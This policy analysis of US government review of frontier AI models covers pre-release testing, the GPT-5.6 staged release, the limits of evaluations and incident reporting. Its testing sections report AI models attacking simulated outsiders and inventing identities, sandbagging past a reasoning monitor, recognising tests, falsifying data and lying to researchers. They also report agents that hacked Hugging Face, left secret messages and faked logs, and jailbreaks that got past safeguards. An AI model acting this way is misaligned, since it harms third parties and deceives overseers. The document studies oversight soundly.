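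Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with weaker safeguards or none, so testers can see what the model can do even where the public version would refuse. This matters if someone later finds a jailbreak or steals the weights. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings, where officials can use secret information about threats.

CAISI can't block a release under these agreements. The Congressional Research Service also pointed out that the earlier agreements didn't provide for telling the public about the tests and left out some frontier developers. Meta isn't among the five companies that have signed so far. NIST didn't announce how many of the 40 evaluations found a serious problem or led a developer to change a model, so their effect can't be judged from the total.

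### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

President Trump's administration came into office opposed to AI regulation, which it thought would slow American companies down. It changed its position in April 2026 because of Anthropic's new model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported a "striking leap" in test scores over its previous best model, and the new model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws alarmed officials. Anthropic offered the model through Project Glasswing, a programme that gave access to organisations Anthropic itself chose, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

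Some of the president's allies blamed Anthropic for the alarm. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, said on a podcast that the company's chief executive had "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos". Sacks conceded that there was "some truth to it" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

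By early May, the administration was considering mandatory clearance for new models. Officials then argued for weeks over how strict and compulsory the programme should be, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). An earlier draft of the order reportedly gave the government 90 days with each model. The version President Trump signed on June 2 allows up to 30 days and makes the process voluntary.

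### Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of the White House order, on review before release, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a classified test of models' cyber ability and a voluntary framework for developers.

The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a covered frontier model. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, but none of them can veto the decision. The law firm Ropes & Gray found it notable that an intelligence agency got this job instead of a civilian body such as NIST. The NSA knows a great deal about cyberattacks because it both carries them out and defends against them. But foreign developers may not want to hand their models to an American spy agency, and the public can't comment on classified criteria.

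Under the framework, a developer would be able to do three things:

1. Ask the government whether a model, including one still in development, counts as a covered frontier model.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property.
3. Work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get early access.

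The 30 days come before the release to partners, though news reports often say they come before the public release. The order sets no limit on how long partners can have a model before everyone else does, and officials held up GPT-5.6 at this stage. The threshold concerns only cyber ability, so being able to help someone design a pathogen wouldn't make a model count as covered.

President Biden's order used a public threshold instead of a classified one. The threshold was 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, which a company could calculate before it began. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that this is only a rough guide to danger, because better algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same amount of computing, and a little further training can add skills without crossing the threshold. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, proposes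 keeping the detailed tests secret but publishing a simple screen that tells developers whether to expect a review. Export rules for encryption have worked this way for decades, with published key lengths and classified assessment methods.

The last clause of Section 3 states that nothing in "this section" authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. The clause doesn't forbid such a requirement under some other law, and another part of the order leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact. The Commerce Department could therefore use export controls against Anthropic ten days later without contradicting the order. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer couldn't rely on it to sue if a review ran past 30 days.

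### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on August 3 that its voluntary AI testing framework was final, but it didn't explain how officials would measure models or say when companies would start using the framework (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Several senators wrote to the administration asking for information.

The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered, who had access to it and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters a good deal to Britain, whose AI Security Institute also tests frontier models before release.

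The NSA has a leading part in the programme. Its deputy director said in late August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but didn't say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The five companies that have testing agreements with CAISI are the most likely participants, though signing one doesn't mean a company has joined the NSA's programme. OpenAI wrote in June that it was helping to develop the framework.

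The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, the self-regulation accord of September 29, is separate from government review. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, and that it centres on independent audits and stronger internal controls. Signing it therefore doesn't show that Meta or Nvidia has agreed to government review.

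The public may also now be learning less from CAISI. De Mooy writes that, days after the president signed the order, the administration reportedly told the office to stop publishing its assessments of models.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was discussing GPT-5.6 with officials before the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic on June 12. As the launch approached, two White House offices, one in charge of cyber policy and the other of science and technology, asked the company to restrict the model to a small group of government-approved partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on June 24. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

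The source said officials had stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. That is understandable, since in OpenAI's own tests GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of skill at exploiting software flaws, while producing about a third as much text. But when OpenAI tested it on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but didn't assemble a complete attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that it fell short of "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in the company's safety policy. The government didn't yet have a finished threshold of its own.

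Altman told his staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report in The Information summarised in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026). He had some reason to blame the government for an unpopular delay, but *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) also cites OpenAI as saying that customers needed government clearance, a stronger claim than the one in the company's announcement.

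OpenAI didn't name the customers in the preview, which began on June 26. Altman posted the same day that the company had been planning an open launch, according to the Center for American Progress. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, complained that appointees were deciding company by company who could use the newest model, with no law, process or oversight.

CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer questions. On July 7 a source confirmed that the administration had given the company a "green light", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI announced late that night that all three GPT-5.6 models would go on general release on July 9.

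Altman said afterwards that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with government officials, including Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Smillie (2026) noted in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* that he didn't say what they were, which makes it hard to judge whether the review justified the delay. If the changes closed serious gaps in the safeguards, the 13-day wait was well worth it. But OpenAI had planned to keep improving the safeguards during the preview anyway, so it might have made some of the changes without officials' involvement. Altman praised the government's technical ability and said he supported such testing "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick".

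The process differed from the one in the executive order on most points:

| | Executive Order 14409 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those above a classified threshold set by the NSA's director | One that officials considered "Mythos-like", before the framework was ready |
| Who starts the process | The developer, by offering access | OpenAI showed officials the model; two White House offices then asked for limits |
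| Time | Up to 30 days before release to partners | 13 days between release to partners and release to the public, with no limit announced in advance |
| Choice of partners | Developer and government together | The government approved each customer, by Altman's account |
| General release | The developer's decision | OpenAI waited for a go-ahead |

### Later releases

The government's role in choosing partners seems to have grown after GPT-5.6. In July, CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now deciding who could join Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak. According to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), it did so through a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House again described participation as voluntary.

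De Mooy writes that by early August roughly 100 organisations had access, but nobody had published the criteria for getting it. Companies with access have better tools than competitors without it, which gives them a commercial advantage. The Center for American Progress also worries about political advantage, and gives the hypothetical example of the administration approving the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that officials have done this, but outsiders would have trouble finding out if they had.

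A restricted launch doesn't by itself show that the government asked for one. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview on its own initiative and later limited direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted users. On July 21, Google announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model specialised in finding and repairing software flaws. Governments and trusted partners got it first, and Google gave no date for a general release, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview*. All three models were unusually good at finding software flaws, so their makers had commercial and legal reasons to be careful with them.

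GPT-6 Astra is a better test of how much control the government has. It was OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical level, so by the company's own measure it was more dangerous than GPT-5.6. OpenAI released it on September 3 to some Daybreak organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers due to follow "in the coming days". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI had earlier slowed the release to add safety tests, but that was the company's own decision. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the tests and safeguards at length but doesn't mention government approval.

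Officials may have reviewed Astra under the August framework and raised no objection, but outsiders could not tell a quick, secret clearance from no clearance at all. GPT-5.6 remains the only model whose developer is publicly known to have limited its launch because officials asked.

### The dispute over de facto licensing

Critics on the left and the right have called the arrangement de facto licensing. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made this argument on the day the GPT-5.6 preview began. The think tank, which is generally friendly to the technology industry, complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, a technology adviser under President Biden, told Politico the system was "almost vibes-based". He thought officials had dismissed the risks for too long and so hadn't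 hired the experts they needed.

The White House rejects the description. After the July go-ahead, an official told Axios that "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about release timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". The official is right that the order requires no permission. A president can't create a licensing scheme by executive order without a statute, and Just Security, an online law journal, expected courts to stop any attempt. The claim that officials granted no permission is less convincing. OpenAI said it had received a green light from government leaders, Smillie reported, and without the request it would have launched the model openly two weeks earlier.

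A request becomes a requirement when a company can't safely refuse it. American courts have drawn this line in free-speech cases where officials pressured private companies instead of making a rule. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may try to persuade a company but may not use threats to make it punish or suppress speech on their behalf. Courts consider the official's words and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned consequences for refusing. It isn't settled whether releasing an AI model counts as speech, but these factors are also sensible to consider for GPT-5.6.

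The evidence is mixed on whether the government pressured OpenAI into cooperating. Lutnick's department had power over OpenAI and had used it against Anthropic two weeks earlier, and OpenAI accepted an arrangement it openly disliked. But Altman described the talks as a "collaborative back and forth", and nobody has reported an explicit threat. OpenAI had also started working with officials before the action against Anthropic, so fear of similar treatment can't explain all of its cooperation. The company was also considering selling shares to the public, which gave it good reason to avoid a fight with the government whether or not anyone threatened it.

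Companies can also face pressure to join a voluntary scheme without any threat. Ropes & Gray warned that when most of an industry joins such a scheme, it tends to become the standard of care that others expect. A developer that stayed out might then have to explain why to customers and investors, or to a court if its model caused harm.

The clearest evidence would come from a company releasing a model over the government's objections. The White House's account would be much more credible if the company faced no consequences, while export controls or cancelled contracts would confirm the critics' view. No company has publicly tried this, and few are likely to after June.

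Published rules could settle, without a confrontation, whether a developer has to wait for the government's review. De Mooy proposes a maximum review period, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power and gave its reasons in writing. Congress could also replace the framework with a statute, as several bills would.

On present evidence, GPT-5.6 went through clearance in practice. Officials had a say in who could use it, and OpenAI waited for their agreement after seeing what had happened to a competitor. But the evidence doesn't show that every frontier model now needs a licence, because Astra came out with no reported government objection.

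## Can tests before release show that a model is safe to clear?

Tests before release can't prove that a model is safe, though they can reveal that it is dangerous. A clean result means only that the testers found no danger with the requests they tried and the tools and time they had, and millions of people will try other things after release.

### Capability, safeguards and behaviour

Officials deciding whether to clear a model need separate tests to find out what it can do at its best, whether its safeguards prevent misuse, and how it behaves when nobody asks it to do harm.

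Testers usually switch off a model's safeguards before a capability test, because refusals can hide what the model can do. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model scored 63 percent on 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical obstacles to making a biological weapon, below the expert benchmark of 80 percent. But it had refused many of the questions, and the score rose to 90 percent when OpenAI counted the refusals as correct answers. The model's real ability lies between the two scores, so it could be above or below the benchmark.

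In a safeguard test, the protections stay on and testers try to get past them. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that Astra's safeguards blocked 82.9 percent of the requests they were supposed to block, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra also answered fewer harmless requests, 95.3 percent compared with 99 percent for Sol.

A capability threshold shows only what a model can do. Developers use such thresholds to decide when a model needs extra scrutiny and safeguards, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite its Critical cyber rating because the company's leaders judged the safeguards sufficient. Officials can likewise use the classified benchmark in the US executive order to choose which models to examine, but not to determine whether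 a release would be safe.

Capability matters more for open-weight models. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and reported on its safeguards separately from its abilities. The safeguards seemed to resist jailbreaks better than those of other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested. But anyone who runs an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards, so officials judging an open-weight release should assume attackers will have the model without them.

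### Two government evaluations

In July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released it on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on July 23, so the testers had at most a week after the launch. The way Moonshot hosted the model also limited which tests they could run.

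One test was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24 percent. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached that stage for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

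The other test was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying the attack. It had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack once. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the testers concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself.

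AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, this time for behaviour. It wanted to see whether the model would go beyond a hacking exercise and attack outsiders. The exercises were difficult, earlier attempts at them had failed, and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet's responses, so Astra couldn't reach any real system.

Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access. In some runs it wrote malicious code for an open-source project, invented false identities, or made useful contributions first to win the developers' trust. When the instructions ruled out internet access more clearly, the number fell to 2 of 500. Astra often asked for permission but sometimes went ahead after getting only an automated reply.

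OpenAI had tested for similar behaviour by planting two vulnerable services near some very hard hacking tasks, to see whether a model would attack them as a shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, did so in 55.4 percent of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did. OpenAI warned that this was limited evidence about other situations, and AISI's results support that warning. On September 28, 25 days after Astra's release, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

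### How much a clean result proves

A safeguard that passes a long run of tests could still fail many times in use. Suppose it fails on a fraction *p* of requests, and each test is an independent random draw from the requests that users will send. The chance that *n* tests all come out clean is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly use the value of *p* that would produce a clean run only 5 percent of the time as a 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a bound of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

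| Attempts without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in ten million comparable requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | up to 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | up to 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | up to 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | up to 10 |

The bound is only an upper limit on the failure rate, and the true rate could be zero. But 3,000 attempts without a failure don't rule out a rate of one failure per thousand requests, and a popular model can receive ten million requests very quickly.

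The same calculation applies to capability tests. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of attack on any of 41 tasks. If those were a random sample, the model might still succeed on up to about 7 percent of similar tasks. The result clearly separates Kimi K3 from the leading models, but it doesn't show that Kimi K3 can't carry out such an attack.

Small tests can easily miss rare behaviour. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, ran Astra through a simulated research task 10,000 times, and the model falsified data in 17 of those runs. If Apollo had stopped after 500 runs, it would have had about a 43 percent chance of seeing no falsification.

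### Why attackers are worse than random users

The calculation assumes that each request is independent and that the tests resemble real use. Neither assumption holds for attackers, who pick the requests most likely to work, change their approach after each refusal, and reuse whatever succeeds. They can also share what works with others. A jailbreak that testers would find once in 100,000 random attempts may work almost every time for someone who knows it, so the average failure rate is a poor measure of the danger. This is partly why a single reported jailbreak could matter so much in the dispute over Fable 5.

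Repeated attempts help even an unskilled attacker. If each independent attempt has a 1 percent chance of working, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers can also divide a harmful project into steps that look harmless and spread them over several accounts.

Test questions may not be independent either. If testers write 3,000 prompts by making small changes to 30 basic ones, the model may respond in much the same way to every version of a basic prompt. The testers could then learn little more than they would from 30 separate questions, and the upper bound would be nearer 10 percent than 0.1 percent.

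A more useful measure is how much effort it takes to find a jailbreak that works on many different prohibited requests. AISI's testers needed minutes to find one in an earlier generation of models and several hours in a later one, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The testers still got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

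OpenAI expects some such jailbreaks to exist for any model of this kind, and tries to make them hard to find. It searched extensively for them before releasing Astra, and one part of its automated testing used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. The searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop attacks, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four outside companies found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. The two results aren't fully comparable, but OpenAI's testers had an advantage because they could read the model's reasoning and the internal rules of its safeguards. A government that tests safeguards should ask for the same access.

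### Models that recognise tests

A model that detects that it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. Testers look for signs of this in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1 percent of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at the highest. Apollo had only three days for its tests, with full access to the model's reasoning on two of them. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw weren't substantial evidence either way.

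Leaving out the runs in which a model mentions the test doesn't fully solve the problem. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Astra may recognise tests without mentioning them. That is hard to check, but OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning much better than earlier models do. When instructed in one exercise on what its reasoning should look like, Astra complied 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra might therefore be able to hide that it has recognised a test, but this result doesn't show that it does so.

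Capability tests are also vulnerable to sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, its score fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the questions it missed on purpose. The same monitor caught nearly all of the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol missed on purpose. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that it has ever hidden an ability by itself. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did. A government that relies on a capability threshold would have the same difficulty, since a sandbagging model could score below the threshold.

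Recognizing a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In AISI's simulations, Astra often considered that the internet might be fake and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks outsiders only when it correctly believes they aren't real, the 60 attacks are much weaker evidence of danger. But AISI noted that in real incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before taking harmful actions.

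More realistic tests are harder for a model to recognise as tests, but they carry their own risks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes tests run with open internet access and some safety filters off. Between July 25 and 28, agents in those tests took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 of 122 runs, according to the technical paper that Willison quoted. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created a GitHub account and approached the maintainer of an open-source project as part of an attempted attack. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no harm. It couldn't tell whether the model had understood that its targets were real.

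OpenAI used a safer method to make its tests realistic. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to AI agents, kept the earlier conversation, and had Astra produce the next part while another model simulated the tools. A judging model compared these runs with the originals and mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6 percent of the time; random guessing would give 50 percent. Astra still showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6 percent of the runs.

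### Tools, time and later changes

Test results depend heavily on the resources testers give the model. AISI found that raising the usual computing limits changed how capable models appeared and how fast frontier models seemed to be improving. It also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so testers have to check how a model reached its answers as well as count the correct ones.

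OpenAI's test of Astra on a widely used browser shows that a test's length can change its result. The model could run up to 64 helper agents at once, and experts supervised it without giving it ideas. It produced a working attack after 29 hours, so a one-day test would have ended without one. The experts then noticed that their copy of the browser lacked some of the normal protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version.

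The security company Irregular got a different result. In its tests, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The targets and working conditions differed, so both results can be right. OpenAI treats its capability results as a lower bound, because a model could do more with better tools or more time. RUSI makes a similar point about harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, and adds that a benchmark score doesn't measure how useful a model would be in a real operation.

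Familiar test material can instead raise a model's scores. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected that some of the old flaws were in the model's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different one from memory. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from flaws that became public after the model's training data ended, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor.

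Developers also change models and their safeguards after testing. Apollo examined a "near-final" version of Astra, and each protection that OpenAI added after finding a jailbreak produced a slightly different system. A fix can cause a new fault, which is why OpenAI reruns old jailbreaks against new versions. The product around a model changes too. On September 29, less than four weeks after the release, OpenAI updated its safety documentation with a section on dots, agents that use Astra and run continuously. Such agents have more chances to do harm than a chatbot that answers one question.

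A clearance should therefore specify the version, tools and safeguards that officials tested. It should also specify which changes would require another test, as the FDA's change control plans do for medical software.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of its internal tests. The company had planned to launch the model in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). On September 28 it confirmed the decision, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

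*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor on two tests. One measured whether it stayed within its authorised task, and the other whether it reported its actions accurately. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model had also tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. The company had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, which makes such faults more serious.

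A capability threshold wouldn't have separated GPT-6 Astra from its successor, since Astra was already at the highest level and still went on sale. The successor failed because of how it behaved, which the benchmark in the US order doesn't measure.

The case is good evidence that a developer will sometimes act on a bad result even with a launch planned. The decision was easier, though, because OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra. And comparing a model with its predecessor works only if the predecessor was safe enough. On the day OpenAI confirmed its decision, AISI published its findings about GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks on outsiders.

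### The case for imperfect tests

Supporters of testing can reply that it is useful even when it can't provide certainty. Small tests are good at catching common failures. Astra attacked outsiders in about 12 percent of AISI's runs with the less explicit instructions. At that rate, 25 independent runs would have had a 96 percent chance of including at least one such attack.

Warnings also give developers time to fix problems. In August, OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It added safety tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It had already paused some training for two weeks after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company used that time to improve the isolation and monitoring of its systems,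 and held back one large training run until August 28. Capability tests can also help outsiders. OpenAI and Irregular both reported the new software flaws Astra had found so that the software's makers could fix them.

This reply is a convincing case for testing, but it supports only a modest kind of clearance. Officials can reasonably say they looked for certain dangers and didn't find them. If they call the model safe, customers may take fewer precautions than they should, and the developer may find it harder to admit a fault later.

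Independent testers make even the modest statement more reliable. AISI found a problem with Astra that OpenAI's own test had missed, and a government office can miss things too. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the NSA's director both sets the US threshold and judges which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch mistakes. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for funding. Officials would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time and money, leaving fewer days for testing in a 30-day review.

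## How can a government watch a model after its release?

A government can learn about a released model from the developer's own monitoring, from incident reports and from further tests. The developer controls much of this information because it holds the records of how people use the model and, under current laws, usually decides whether an incident is serious enough to report.

### What developers can see

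The developer of a hosted model can record each request, the model's answer, the account involved and any tools the model used. Anthropic used this kind of monitoring to catch the Chinese state-sponsored group that attacked about 30 targets in 2025. It noticed suspicious activity in mid-September, spent ten days working out the extent of the operation and banned accounts as it identified them. It also alerted the targets and the authorities. The attackers had split their work into small tasks that looked harmless, so checking requests one at a time could easily have missed them.

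Officials see these records only if the company shares them or a legal demand forces it to. They can also negotiate for more monitoring. Anthropic, for example, made some monitoring commitments to end the June order against Fable 5.

Developers can miss incidents in their own records too. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, the logs of what a model did during a task, for hacking tests in which its models had broken into real systems, and found three. In August it noticed that the search had skipped some transcripts, which contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much larger search that followed, in which the company scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. This search found the same four cases and nothing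 else as serious.

Anthropic has since built a classifier that works during a test instead of months later. If a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Sometimes the victim still notices an attack before the developer does, as when Hugging Face detected and stopped the July attack by OpenAI's agents days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests, KQED reported.

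### The privacy cost

Anthropic's large search covered logs from testing, training and similar work. A search of customers' conversations would be far more intrusive, because people tell chatbots about their health, their legal problems and their employers' secrets. Software can do most of the reading, but staff have to check some of what it flags, and most flags will be wrong if real threats are rare.

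Suppose one conversation in a million is dangerous, and a classifier catches 90 percent of those but wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless conversations. Out of 100 million conversations, it would catch 90 dangerous ones and flag about 100,000 harmless ones. Staff would have to review more than a thousand innocent people's conversations for each dangerous one.

Developers can intrude less on users' privacy by studying groups of conversations. Anthropic's Clio system, which the company described in 2024, sorts conversations by topic and removes private details before analysts see the results. A government could learn from these results whether more people are using a model for hacking, but not who they are. Some business customers have agreements that the developer won't keep their requests. These agreements protect confidential work but leave no stored requests to examine after an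 incident.

A US government order that a company search its customers' messages might also violate the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches, because a court could treat the company as the government's agent. The federal law on child abuse images avoids this problem by requiring online services to report the images they find, but not to search for them. An AI law could do the same, though a company could then report less by searching less carefully.

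### Rules on reporting incidents

No US federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents, though the proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would. California's SB 53 has required such reports since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will require them from January 1, 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the version of the RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March closely tracks California's law. In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, sets specific deadlines.

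| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Death or injury after someone steals, alters or gains access to weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from loss of control; or a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES); for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police | $1 million per violation |
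| New York RAISE Act | The same four | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious cybersecurity breach; a death; or serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 2, 5, 10 and 15 days respectively, after the developer learns of its model's involvement | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | None in the code; under the AI Act, €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

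New York's deadline is shorter than California's, but it may start later. According to the governor's memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the 72 hours start when a developer has "made or reached the determination" that an incident occurred, so a company that spends a month deciding could still report on time.

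The European triggers are broader because a serious cyberattack counts even if it injures nobody. The two state laws define catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) objects that a government will already know about a disaster of that size. It proposes requiring reports of stolen weights or loss of control even if no harm followed.

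A California incident report can also be very short. According to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, it must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The public can't get the reports through records requests. CalMatters (2025) reports that legislators and the governor can see them, possibly with parts blacked out. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) adds that the state may share them with the federal government.

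Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries could reveal dangers before a model's release. But Arnold and Llerena warn that companies have a reason to assess less if a law requires them to report their assessments but sets no minimum standards for those assessments.

### SB 53's first year

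The July attack on Hugging Face was the first major test of California's law. It injured nobody, so Arnold and Llerena ruled out three of the law's four triggers. The fourth requires that a model deceive its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. They thought OpenAI could dispute each of these conditions, especially the last. Cal OES's deputy director for homeland security was more definite, telling a state hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported.

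Later evidence weakens that conclusion. At the end of August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Around 700 agents had joined the attack. Arnold and Llerena had written in July that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. If the agents did fake their logs, deception is much easier to show, and the main question is whether the attack revealed a greater risk of catastrophe.

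The investigation can't show whether OpenAI should have reported sooner. OpenAI had noticed something irregular in May, but it gave the researchers access to only 18 days of activity, and the researchers agreed not to examine how well the company had responded.

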